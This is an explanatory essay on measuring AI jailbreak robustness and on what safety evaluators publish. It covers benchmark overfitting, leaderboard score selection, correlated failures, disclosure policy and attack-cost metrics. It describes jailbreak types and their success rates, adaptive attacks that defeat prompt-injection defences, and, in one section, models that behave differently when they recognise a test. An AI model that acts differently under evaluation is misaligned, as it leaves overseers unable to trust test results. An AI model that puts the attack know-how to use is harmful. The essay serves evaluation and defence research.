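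None of the studies above did this. Galisai and colleagues and *Intent Laundering* matched the requests but changed their form, while Young used different requests. Such an experiment also needs more requests than researchers commonly use. With 500 in each half, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points, but with 50 in each half the margin would be about 12 points and the result would be inconclusive. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often test on as few as 40 or 50.

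The test software would have to stay the same too. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of message template, numerical precision and filtering, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Someone who compared two releases without keeping these choices the same could mistake a difference of that size for overfitting.

Beyer and colleagues also point out that the prompts in common datasets are repetitive, short and mostly in English. They think this lack of variety leaves blind spots and helps explain why simple changes of tense or language have worked as jailbreaks. A model could learn these patterns without memorising any prompt. In the experiment above, this would help equally on the public and private halves, because both follow the same patterns. The weakness would show up only when the tester changed the style.

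### How long does a benchmark stay useful?

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, used a system called BenchRisk to score 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against problems that could mislead their users. One of its five scores, longevity, covers problems that develop over time, such as developers training on the test items.

For each possible problem, experts estimate a severity between 0 and 1 and start by assuming the problem is certain to occur. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting repeated runs lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up these points and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

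AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28. Several safety benchmarks scored near zero, including AIRBench (4) and RealToxicityPrompts (0). McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the benchmarks' purpose, since academic researchers publish test items so that others can repeat the work.

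These scores measure precautions, so they don't show how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues looked for actual decay by tracking the best results on seven benchmarks over time. Models improved more slowly on the private version of ARC-AGI than on the others, but the team acknowledges that seven cases are too few for a conclusion. Results on a reasoning test can also rise because models reason better. One BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, which is a reason for some caution about AILuminate's first place.

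A benchmark can also hold up over time but cover too little. Galisai and colleagues took the requests they rewrote from AILuminate, which scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. Precautions against training on the test items don't address styles of request that the test leaves out.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can also improve a published score without changing how they train a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models' general ability, before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

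Publishing only the best result from several versions of a model raises the safety score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer has 27 versions, attacks succeed 10% of the time on each, and a tester makes 200 attempts on every version. By chance, the measured rates will typically differ from 10% by about 2 percentage points, and the lowest of the 27 will typically be about 6%. If the developer publishes only that rate, attacks will succeed much more often than it suggests, even though every test was fair.

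Companies with more data from Chatbot Arena also had an advantage in training. The study conservatively estimates that even limited extra training data from the ranking could produce relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a similar test. It interprets these gains as models fitting the ranking rather than improving in general. Because the ranking measures general ability, this finding doesn't show that anyone has fitted a model to a safety ranking. Developers would have a similar motive to do so if buyers paid attention to one.

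### Do different models fail together?

If developers train on the same public tests, buy the same data or install the same filters, their models may have the same blind spots. This would resemble the crowding among quantitative funds before the August 2007 unwind, when many of them used the same risk models.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, for example to screen job applicants, the overall quality of decisions can fall. This can occur even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone, and even if nothing unexpected happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that Bommasani and colleagues later extended the concern to products built on the same AI model, which may all inherit its biases.

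Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), language models forecast the answers to 50 questions, and the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. The 0.68 figure applies to forecasts by copies of one model, so it doesn't show how often models from different developers fail on the same attack.

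The evidence is mixed on whether different models' safeguards share the same weaknesses. The rewritten requests in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark worked better than the originals on every company's models, which suggests a common weakness. But Franco found little overlap between the weak points of three models from a single company, where shared training methods should matter most.

In Young's study, 291 of the 1,445 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten filters. If the filters made their mistakes independently, their overall error rates would imply about 41 such prompts. The filters were wrong about harmful prompts much more often than about harmless ones, and using separate error rates for the two groups raises the expected number to about 139. Separating easy harmful prompts from difficult ones would probably raise it further.

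*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and test items one includes. The 291 shared failures are real and useful to an attacker whichever baseline one chooses. But the baseline affects how we explain them, because filters can fail together on a prompt that is hard for all of them even if their developers shared nothing.

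Shared failures also affect attackers differently from how crowding affects investors. Suppose ten systems each block 90% of attacks, and someone tries one attack on all of them. The chance that at least one system fails is 65% (1 − 0.9^10) if the systems fail independently, but only 10% if they all fail on the same attacks. An attacker who needs to break just one system and is willing to try several therefore does better when the systems have different weaknesses.

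Shared weaknesses let attackers reuse an attack that works on one system against the rest. They also make layered defences less effective. A company using three filters that each miss 10% of attacks can expect 0.1% to get past all three if the filters fail independently, but 10% if they have identical blind spots. The parallel with August 2007 is only partial, because one fund's sales then caused losses at other funds, whereas a jailbreak on one model doesn't weaken another.

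### When the model recognises the test

A test can also fail without an outside attacker, because the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this with malware that checks whether it is running in an analyst's isolated environment. If the malware finds signs of one, it may crash, wait or imitate a harmless program, so that it attacks only on a real victim's computer.

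Aonzo and colleagues don't claim that AI agents are malicious. Training alone could make an agent behave differently under test, and the published result would still be too favourable. Tools make this more likely, because an agent that can read files or check the time has more clues about whether it is being tested.

Early evidence suggests that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Aonzo and colleagues cite research in which simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real-world ones using the internal activity of leading open-weight models. The effect appears to grow with model size. But detecting a test may not make a model behave any better. A tester could check this by running the same tasks in environments with more or less obvious signs of a test and comparing how often the model misbehaves in each. Aonzo and colleagues recommend running such tests and reporting the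 worst result instead of the average.

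## How much of a safety test should be published?

Evaluators can decide separately whether to publish a safety test's method, its items (the harmful requests themselves), the attacks that disguise those requests, each system's score, and the breakdown of that score by kind of harm. They can also choose when to publish.

The method, working attacks, test items and scores of a safety test are useful to different people. Researchers need the method to judge whether a score means anything, and attackers learn little from it. Attackers can use a working attack as it is, but buyers have no use for one. The test items matter most to developers, who could train on them. Scores are the hardest part to decide on, because buyers and attackers both want to know which systems are weakest in which areas.

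### Announcing what the test will cover

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked when an authority should announce where it will check. One of his examples is a road with too few police to cover it all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine drivers $200 for each patrolled mile on which they speed. If the police keep the locations secret, speeding on any mile carries a 10% chance of a fine, so the expected cost is $20. A driver who gains $15 per mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, but one who gains $30 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the locations, both drivers will slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90.

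Secrecy therefore works better on the first driver and announcement on the second. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Pupils who learn easily will study a whole subject for an unpredictable exam, while those who find learning hard may give up unless the teacher tells them what to study.

In a safety test, the developer is the driver, each mile is a kind of attack it could learn to block, and a bad score is the fine. The developer saves money by leaving a weakness alone, and the evaluator can test only some kinds of attack. Announcing part of the plan may work better than announcing all or none of it. If the police announce that all ten patrols will be somewhere on one 50-mile stretch, the chance of a fine there is 20% a mile, the expected fine is $40 a mile, and even the second driver obeys for all 50 miles. An evaluator could likewise publish a list of attack types and keep secret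 which ones it will use.

Publishing a short list of what will be tested is riskier for a safety test than for a school test, because attackers can use the list to work out which attacks the developer had no reason to block. Lazear's speeding example doesn't include this risk, since nobody in it gains from knowing where other people speed.

### The costs of secrecy

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) ask whether bank regulators should reveal the models behind their stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Banks that know the model can invest heavily in assets whose risk it underestimates, but banks that don't know it may avoid loans that would benefit society because they fear failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier to pass. Even so, Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may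 be best, for example if a shortage of capital at a bank would not do much harm.

A secret safety test might also make developers too cautious. A developer that can't tell what the testers will count as harmful may train its model to refuse ordinary questions about chemistry. Publishing the grading standard would reduce that problem without revealing any test items.

Secrecy can also fail because protecting a weak point draws attention to it. Robert Powell, a political scientist, modelled this in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). In the model, a government knows which of its sites are weak, but terrorists don't. Extra guards at a weak site limit the damage from an attack there, but they also show terrorists that the site is weak. If extra guards do no more good at weak sites than at strong ones, the government places its guards the same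 way regardless of which sites are weak. If they do more good at weak sites, protecting those sites can be worth revealing the weakness.

An evaluator that hides only bad results still reveals which models did badly. Suppose it ranks ten models and leaves out the biology score of any model that fails more than 20% of the time. If two scores are missing, an attacker knows which two models to try. Hiding all ten biology scores would reveal nothing about any of the models.

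Peter Swire, a legal scholar, tried to reconcile the military habit of hiding defences with the view, common in computer security, that hiding them is useless. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he argues that secrecy works best against an attacker who meets a defence for the first time, and badly against attackers who can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Disclosure helps more when defenders can use the information to change the defence.

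By Swire's criteria, keeping an ordinary weakness in a popular chatbot secret does little to delay attackers, since people can try thousands of prompts and share the ones that work. Secrecy is more useful when a weakness lets people get help with biological weapons, because attackers are few and a single success could be a disaster. The criteria are harder to apply to open-weight models. Attackers can test a downloaded copy as often as they like, so its weaknesses won't stay secret for long, but disclosing them won't let the developer fix the copies people already have.

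### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The US Federal Reserve runs a stress test of the largest banks every year and uses the projected losses to help set how much capital each must hold. It had long published the hypothetical recessions used in the test, but not the full models that project losses from them. Banks complained that this made their capital requirements too unpredictable to plan for, and their trade groups sued in December 2024.

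On 24 October 2025, the Fed issued two proposals about its bank stress tests (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The first invited comment on the models and on a plan to seek comment on each year's scenarios and any material change to the models. The second invited comment on the 2026 scenarios.

The Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 while it considered public comments on its stress test models. Barr (2026), one of its governors, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. He had opposed public comment on the models because he expected it to make the tests stagnate, and he argued that the freeze was already an example because it left requirements at outdated levels.

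The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules differ little from the proposals, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed will seek comment every year and, from 2028, average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count. That should make gaming the test harder, because a bank that arranges its holdings to do well in one shock may do badly in the other.

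Barr cast the only vote against the reforms and warned that they would weaken both the test and the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, goes further and wants the Fed to stop using the test to set banks' capital requirements. The Fed would instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses, which would give banks less reason to game it.

The final rules are too new to show how much banks will exploit what they learn. Barr's worry about stagnation may apply even more to AI, because new jailbreaks appear far faster than a regulator can collect public comments. The Fed also has an advantage over AI evaluators, because publishing its models doesn't make the next recession more likely to take the form they handle worst. An attacker can read a published safety test and choose an attack it doesn't cover.

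### The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report new results and give one of the most detailed explanations of what an evaluator chose to withhold. They sent a model 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then with various known jailbreaks, and compared the shares of unsafe answers. Every attack was static and used a single message.

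All eight models are open-weight. The team chose them mostly by number of downloads, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. The three smaller ones come from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba, and the five larger ones from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. It varied widely between kinds of harm:

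| Category | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
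| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models gave unsafe answers to plain requests about sexual content 13 times as often as to plain requests about violent crimes. When the requests used jailbreaks, the two rates were almost the same. A buyer who saw only the plain results would greatly overestimate how safe the models are on violent crime when someone uses a jailbreak. The team tested only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, so these rates don't describe ordinary harmful requests.

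Success rates varied more by the kind of attack than by the kind of harm. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct attempts to override instructions and two kinds of small alteration to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The team left one other attack out of the results because the automated grader couldn't judge it properly.

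### Three models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in response to plain requests, and GPT-OSS 120B got worse by only 3.3 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero, so the overall gap of 7.57 points describes neither group well.

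Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the negative gaps. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests and given harmless answers by accident. Such a failure seems more likely in a small model than in these three, although larger models can also fail to decode some disguises. The grader may have missed harmful answers that were themselves encoded. Or the models may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, even harmless requests.

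A tester could check the last explanation by putting harmless requests into the same disguises and counting refusals. Maple and colleagues suggest that future work separate refusals triggered by the disguise from those triggered by the harm. Chance may also play a part, since each model received only 264 plain requests. An 11% rate means about 29 unsafe answers, and five more or fewer would change the rate by about two points.

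The grader is a bigger source of doubt. When the team compared it with human judgements, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. A grader with that second error rate would report at least 37.9% of any model's answers as unsafe, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The grader must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. As a result, readers can't use the sample's error rates to correct the published figures.

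The human judgements have limits too. Nine reviewers agreed well on whether answers were unsafe in a first batch of 40 (0.88, where 1 is full agreement), but a single reviewer labelled the other 819. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They are more confident in comparisons between models because the same grader scored every model, though its errors could still favour some models.

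The gap was 19.8 points in v0.5, the previous version of the benchmark. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader changed between versions.

### What MLCommons withholds

MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a resilience gap for each model, but it publishes results by type of harm and type of attack only as averages across all the models. A reader can learn that jailbreaks work well against safeguards on weapons, but not which of the eight models has the weakest safeguards in that area.

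It also withholds which attacks it used, the disguised requests, and the software that produced them. But it publishes its classification of attacks, which has eight broad categories and 17 narrower types, and it aims to include at least one attack from every category. This resembles the partial announcement in the road example, because developers know the range of attacks but not which ones were selected. Attackers can still learn from the averages by type that role-play works better than encoding, though many of them surely know that already.

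The rules also keep the grader's design private. MLCommons publishes its scoring standard and measured error rates, but not the AI models, prompts and thresholds it uses, so that developers can't tune their systems to the grader. Leitner and Williams's argument supports this division, because developers can learn what counts as harmful from the published standard without seeing a grader they could exploit.

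Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible, because an evaluator can publish more later but can't recall a published result. They therefore judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause instead of the typical harm. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials. The last factor matters because an attacker who already has the knowledge but can't get the ingredients gains little from a jailbreak.

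This reasoning led MLCommons to different plans for the two most sensitive categories. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average score across all models. For child sexual exploitation, it intends to publish each model's score in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such abuse would find these scores valuable.

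MLCommons requires all detailed scores to come with margins of error. The current version can't meet this requirement in any category. Each category has only 24 requests, so a single different answer changes a model's plain-request rate by about 4 points, and the margin would also have to account for the grader's mistakes.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can access the full evidence, including the attacks, answers and human labels, under controlled conditions. Developers received 14 days' notice before testing. They could keep their results out only if a model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and no developer did so.

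### How FAR.AI and developers decide

FAR.AI published more about each model with its July leaderboard than MLCommons does. Its public report gives the cost of breaking each model in each area of harm, which MLCommons withholds. FAR.AI redacted the operational details of successful jailbreaks and sent the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. Timm and colleagues offer the unredacted report on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, who must state their organisation and intended use.

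| Part of the test | MLCommons v1.0 | FAR.AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Public, except the grader's setup | Public, including the grader's model and thresholds |
| Harmful requests | From a public set of about 12,000 | A few public examples |
| Attacks | Public categories, secret attacks | Public descriptions, redacted details |
| Overall score of each model | Public | Public |
| Score of each model by harm | Secret | Public |
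| Before release | Notice to developers | Unredacted report to frontier companies |

The difference makes some sense because FAR.AI tested hosted models, which are easier to repair than the open-weight models that MLCommons tested. But FAR.AI's approach relies more on its measurements. It gives confidence intervals for the number of jailbreaks found, but these account for chance in the choice of attacks and not for the grader's mistakes. MLCommons would not consider that margin sufficient. Timm and colleagues reply that the mistakes were similar across models and so don't change the comparison between them.

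Sending companies a report in advance can also give them time to repair a system before attackers learn that it is the weakest. In the invented example of four AI systems, if the tester publishes at once and the developer repairs the weakest system after 8 weeks, about 4,180 attacks succeed over the year. If the tester tells only the developer and publishes after the repair, also at 8 weeks, the total falls to about 3,520. But the developer may work more slowly without public pressure, and private notice loses its advantage if it delays the repair to about 25 weeks. A firm publication date can keep some of the pressure, and security researchers often set one when they report software flaws.

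In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could help evaluators decide what to disclose about each one and to whom. An evaluator might describe a minor jailbreak publicly soon after it's fixed, but tell only the affected developers about a severe one. Evaluators still need a separate rule for whether to publish a model's average score or its results for each type of harm, because the scale grades individual jailbreaks.

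State laws give developers wide discretion over what they disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. That limit matters because a precise explanation could point attackers to the weakness, as in Powell's model.

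New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar list of permitted redactions, covering public safety, trade secrets, privacy and information that other laws protect. That version also gave the state's attorney general access to a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the redaction rules that apply from January 2027 should be similar to California's. Both laws govern developers, so independent evaluators can set their own release policies.

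### Private and renewed test items

A private test set prevents developers from training on the exact items. MLCommons took its harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. The requests in the October jailbreak benchmark came from the practice set, so a developer could have trained its model to refuse them in plain form. That would lower the plain-request rate and make the resilience gap look larger. MLCommons plans to use the private set in future.

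Testing a hosted model can reveal private test items to its developer, because every request goes to the developer's servers. Maple and colleagues left hosted models out of this version partly for that reason and partly because some companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing. An evaluator who wants to rank the most widely used chatbots must either trust the developers to delete the requests or replace the items after each round.

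*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that evaluators can easily replace. A program starts with 200 harmful goals and uses existing attack methods to turn them into a large pool of prompts. It tries the prompts on four small open models and keeps those that work best. The evaluator then gives the same prompts to every model under test. To replace the test, the evaluator reruns the program with new attacks, different models in place of those four, or a different random draw.

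The most effective selection of prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models that were not used to build it, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool and 18.4% for the HarmBench test set. But it distinguished only 71% of pairs of models with confidence, while a selection that took the best prompts for each goal in turn distinguished 84% and succeeded 73.3% of the time. If nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, the scores are too close together to rank the models reliably.

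Renewing a test also makes progress harder to follow, because the new edition may be easier or harder than the last. An evaluator can account for this by running both editions on the same older model. Suppose that model fails 20% of the old prompts and 30% of the new ones, and its successor fails 24% of the new ones. The developer has improved the model, even though the published failure rate rose from 20% to 24%.

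New items from the same program may still share a style, which a developer could learn without seeing the next edition. Adding new attack methods at each renewal would reduce this risk more than drawing again at random from the old ones.

### What repeated scores give away

A developer can learn about private test items from the scores alone if the evaluator lets it submit many versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines this problem in machine-learning contests, where entrants see a score after each submission. If a contest has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, an entrant can submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every answer in the sets that score below half, and then take the majority answer to each question. The combined answers should get about 60% of the hidden questions right, or about 79% with 1,000 submissions. The entrant would still get only about half of any new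 questions right, having learned nothing about the subject.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. If a developer's best failure rate so far is 10% and the margin is 2 points, a version that fails 9% of the time still shows as 10%, while one that fails 7% of the time gets a new score. This keeps small chance differences from guiding the developer. Blum and Hardt prove that the reported best stays close to the true value even after a very large number of submissions, if the test has enough items.

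The Ladder needs a change before it would suit published safety scores. A contest rewards the best entry, but buyers need to know about the version on sale. If a new release is weaker than the last, the Ladder would keep showing the older, better score. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development and then publish one ordinary measurement of the released model. Limiting the number of submissions would also help by preventing a developer from publishing only the luckiest of many results.

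### A public policy with a secret draw

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to randomize the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The program assumes that attackers who watch the patrols can learn how often police check each place, but not where police will be on a given day.

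Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals, and an attack would do 2 units of damage at the first terminal and 1 at the second. The patrol stops any attack at the terminal it is guarding. If it always guards the first, attackers go to the second and do 1 unit of damage. If it chooses at random, guarding the first terminal two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, the expected damage is 2 × 1/3 at the first and 1 × 2/3 at the second, or about 0.67 at either. The airport could publish those odds without giving attackers a better choice.

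Attacks on airports are so rare that the absence of one is weak evidence that the program works. But the principle suits safety tests. An evaluator can publish its full list of harms and attack types, with the probability of testing each, and randomly choose which to test only after the developer has fixed the version for release. The most dangerous kinds of misuse should be more likely to be tested, but no kind should have so low a chance of being tested that a developer can safely ignore it. If the evaluator tests all models in a round on the same selection, their scores remain comparable.

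### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find an evaluator's mistakes or favouritism. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had helped to create their attacks, but discovered after the tests that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested. The overlap may have made that model look worse, though they calculated that removing the attack would not change its grade. They disclosed the problem, which readers could not have found themselves because the list of attacks is secret.

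Publishing the method and the error rates still allows some scrutiny. Anyone who compares the grader's 37.9% error rate with the much lower unsafe rates can see that they conflict. For what stays unpublished, Maple and colleagues propose keeping timestamped records of every test and letting independent reviewers check them, so that nobody has to rely on the evaluator's own account.

That answer depends on who the reviewers are. So far, an organisation that belongs to MLCommons has reviewed how the team built the attacks. The benchmark's long list of authors includes an employee of Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models. A reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing, although none of this shows bias. FAR.AI has a different problem, because it decides which researchers are "established". A capable newcomer, or a critic of FAR.AI, might struggle to get the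 full report.

An evaluator can also let anyone partly check a secret test. Before testing, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the test files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When it retires the test items, it can release them so that readers can confirm they are the ones it used. It should hold back any attack that still works, possibly for years in the case of open-weight models.

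## Which safety measures stay valid when attackers respond?

A published safety figure stays valid if it would still be true after every attacker read it and responded. "Attacks succeed 5% of the time" stops describing real attacks once people drop the methods that fail. "Testers broke this system for $300" stays true until the developer repairs it, because nothing attackers learn makes the same attack more expensive. But someone else may break the system for $30. Buyers want to know that nobody can break it cheaply, which is much harder to establish.

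Each common measure depends on an assumption about attackers, who can respond by stepping outside it:

| Measure | Assumption about attackers | How they can step outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a fixed set of attacks | They use the tested mix | Keep only what works, or try something new |
| Success of the best attack found | They have no better method and try no more often than the testers | Try more often or search longer |
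| Success against an attacker who knows the defence | They are no more skilled or better equipped than the testers | Use stronger tools than the testers had |
| Cost to break | They search as the testers did, at the same prices | Search better, pay less or share the result |
| Certified robustness | They make only small changes to a given input | Rewrite the whole request |

### Average success and the best attack found

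Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate means little without a threat model that states which harmful requests attackers make, what counts as success, and what methods and resources attackers have. Attackers who read a published average success rate may no longer fit the threat model behind it, as in the earlier example where attackers switch methods.

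An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another on the same model. The first method got 392 tries per request, and the second got one. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. The team also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different grader.

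A rate for the best attack found, with many tries allowed, comes closer to what a persistent attacker can do. Testing thousands of tries is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller test:

success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α.

When many requests almost never succeed, the exponent α is small and extra tries help little. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries. With α = 0.4, about 76% will succeed within 1,000 tries, but with α = 0.1 only about 52% will. Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

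Rankings of attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, an attack that was less successful on a single try overtook the other by the fifteenth. A curve of success rate by number of tries is therefore safer to publish than a single point on it. Predictions from the curve still hold only for the attack, system and grader tested, and they assume that tries are independent, which real attempts aren't.

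The grader can mislead readers even if attackers don't change anything. If a system's true failure rate is p, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the grader catches) × p + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and a grader judges 80% of the attacks correctly on each. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different errors on each system. On the first, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones. Attackers who trusted the measured rates would focus on the second system, even though it is no weaker than the first.

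### An attacker who knows the defence

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is easy to change, should need to stay secret. In a safety test that follows this principle, the testers get a full description of the safeguard and can design attacks against it. Publishing the design afterwards gives real attackers little information that the testers didn't have.

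Results under this rule can differ greatly from results on fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences are meant to keep an AI agent on its user's task when a document contains hostile instructions. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

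These research defences were tested one at a time, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could get through several layers on a commercial service. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten. They did not study how hard it was, which matters a great deal to an attacker with a budget of $200.

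A test against knowledgeable attackers also goes out of date as attackers get better tools. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 500 pairings. Success depended mainly on the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general knowledge test, and fell sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. A system's old score will therefore become too favourable if the system stays the same while downloadable models improve. Three early Llama models were exceptions that resisted much more capable attackers, so strong safety training can keep a score valid for longer. Evaluators could help readers judge whether a score is out of date by naming the attacking model.

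### Cost as computation

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers use such estimates to compare the cost of an attack with its reward. A system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same break ten times or more.

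The definition refers to the lowest cost for anyone, so a successful test can only show that the cost is no higher than what the testers paid. An unsuccessful test shows that the testers' method is expensive, but another method may be cheap.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure cost in computation instead of money. They count the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, which for each pass through a model is roughly

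2 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are words or pieces of words. An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 250 tokens performs about 4 trillion operations. For each attack, the team plots the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request, and notes where the curve reaches 50%. Cheaper chips don't change this figure, though a better attack does.

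Results from this method show that measuring the computation needed for only one type of attack can be misleading. Among Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the computation needed for 50% success by a factor of 20 for an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text. For an attack that uses ready-made templates, the computation rose by a factor of only 2.8, and the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries. A developer who published only the first figure would appear to have made great progress, but attackers would use the templates instead.

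Which of two models better resists an attack can depend on how much computation the attacker uses. Against an attack that rewrites its requests, the ordinary version of one small Qwen model held up better than its safety-trained version when the attacker used little computation, but worse when the attacker used more.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and used no attacks tailored to a particular defence. Their absolute figures for computation also look too low. Their own formula gives about 32 trillion operations for one pass of the grading model over 2,000 tokens, which is more than the total they report for several complete attacks. Their comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable. Measuring only computation also leaves out skill, time and the trouble of replacing closed accounts.

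### From a search to a price

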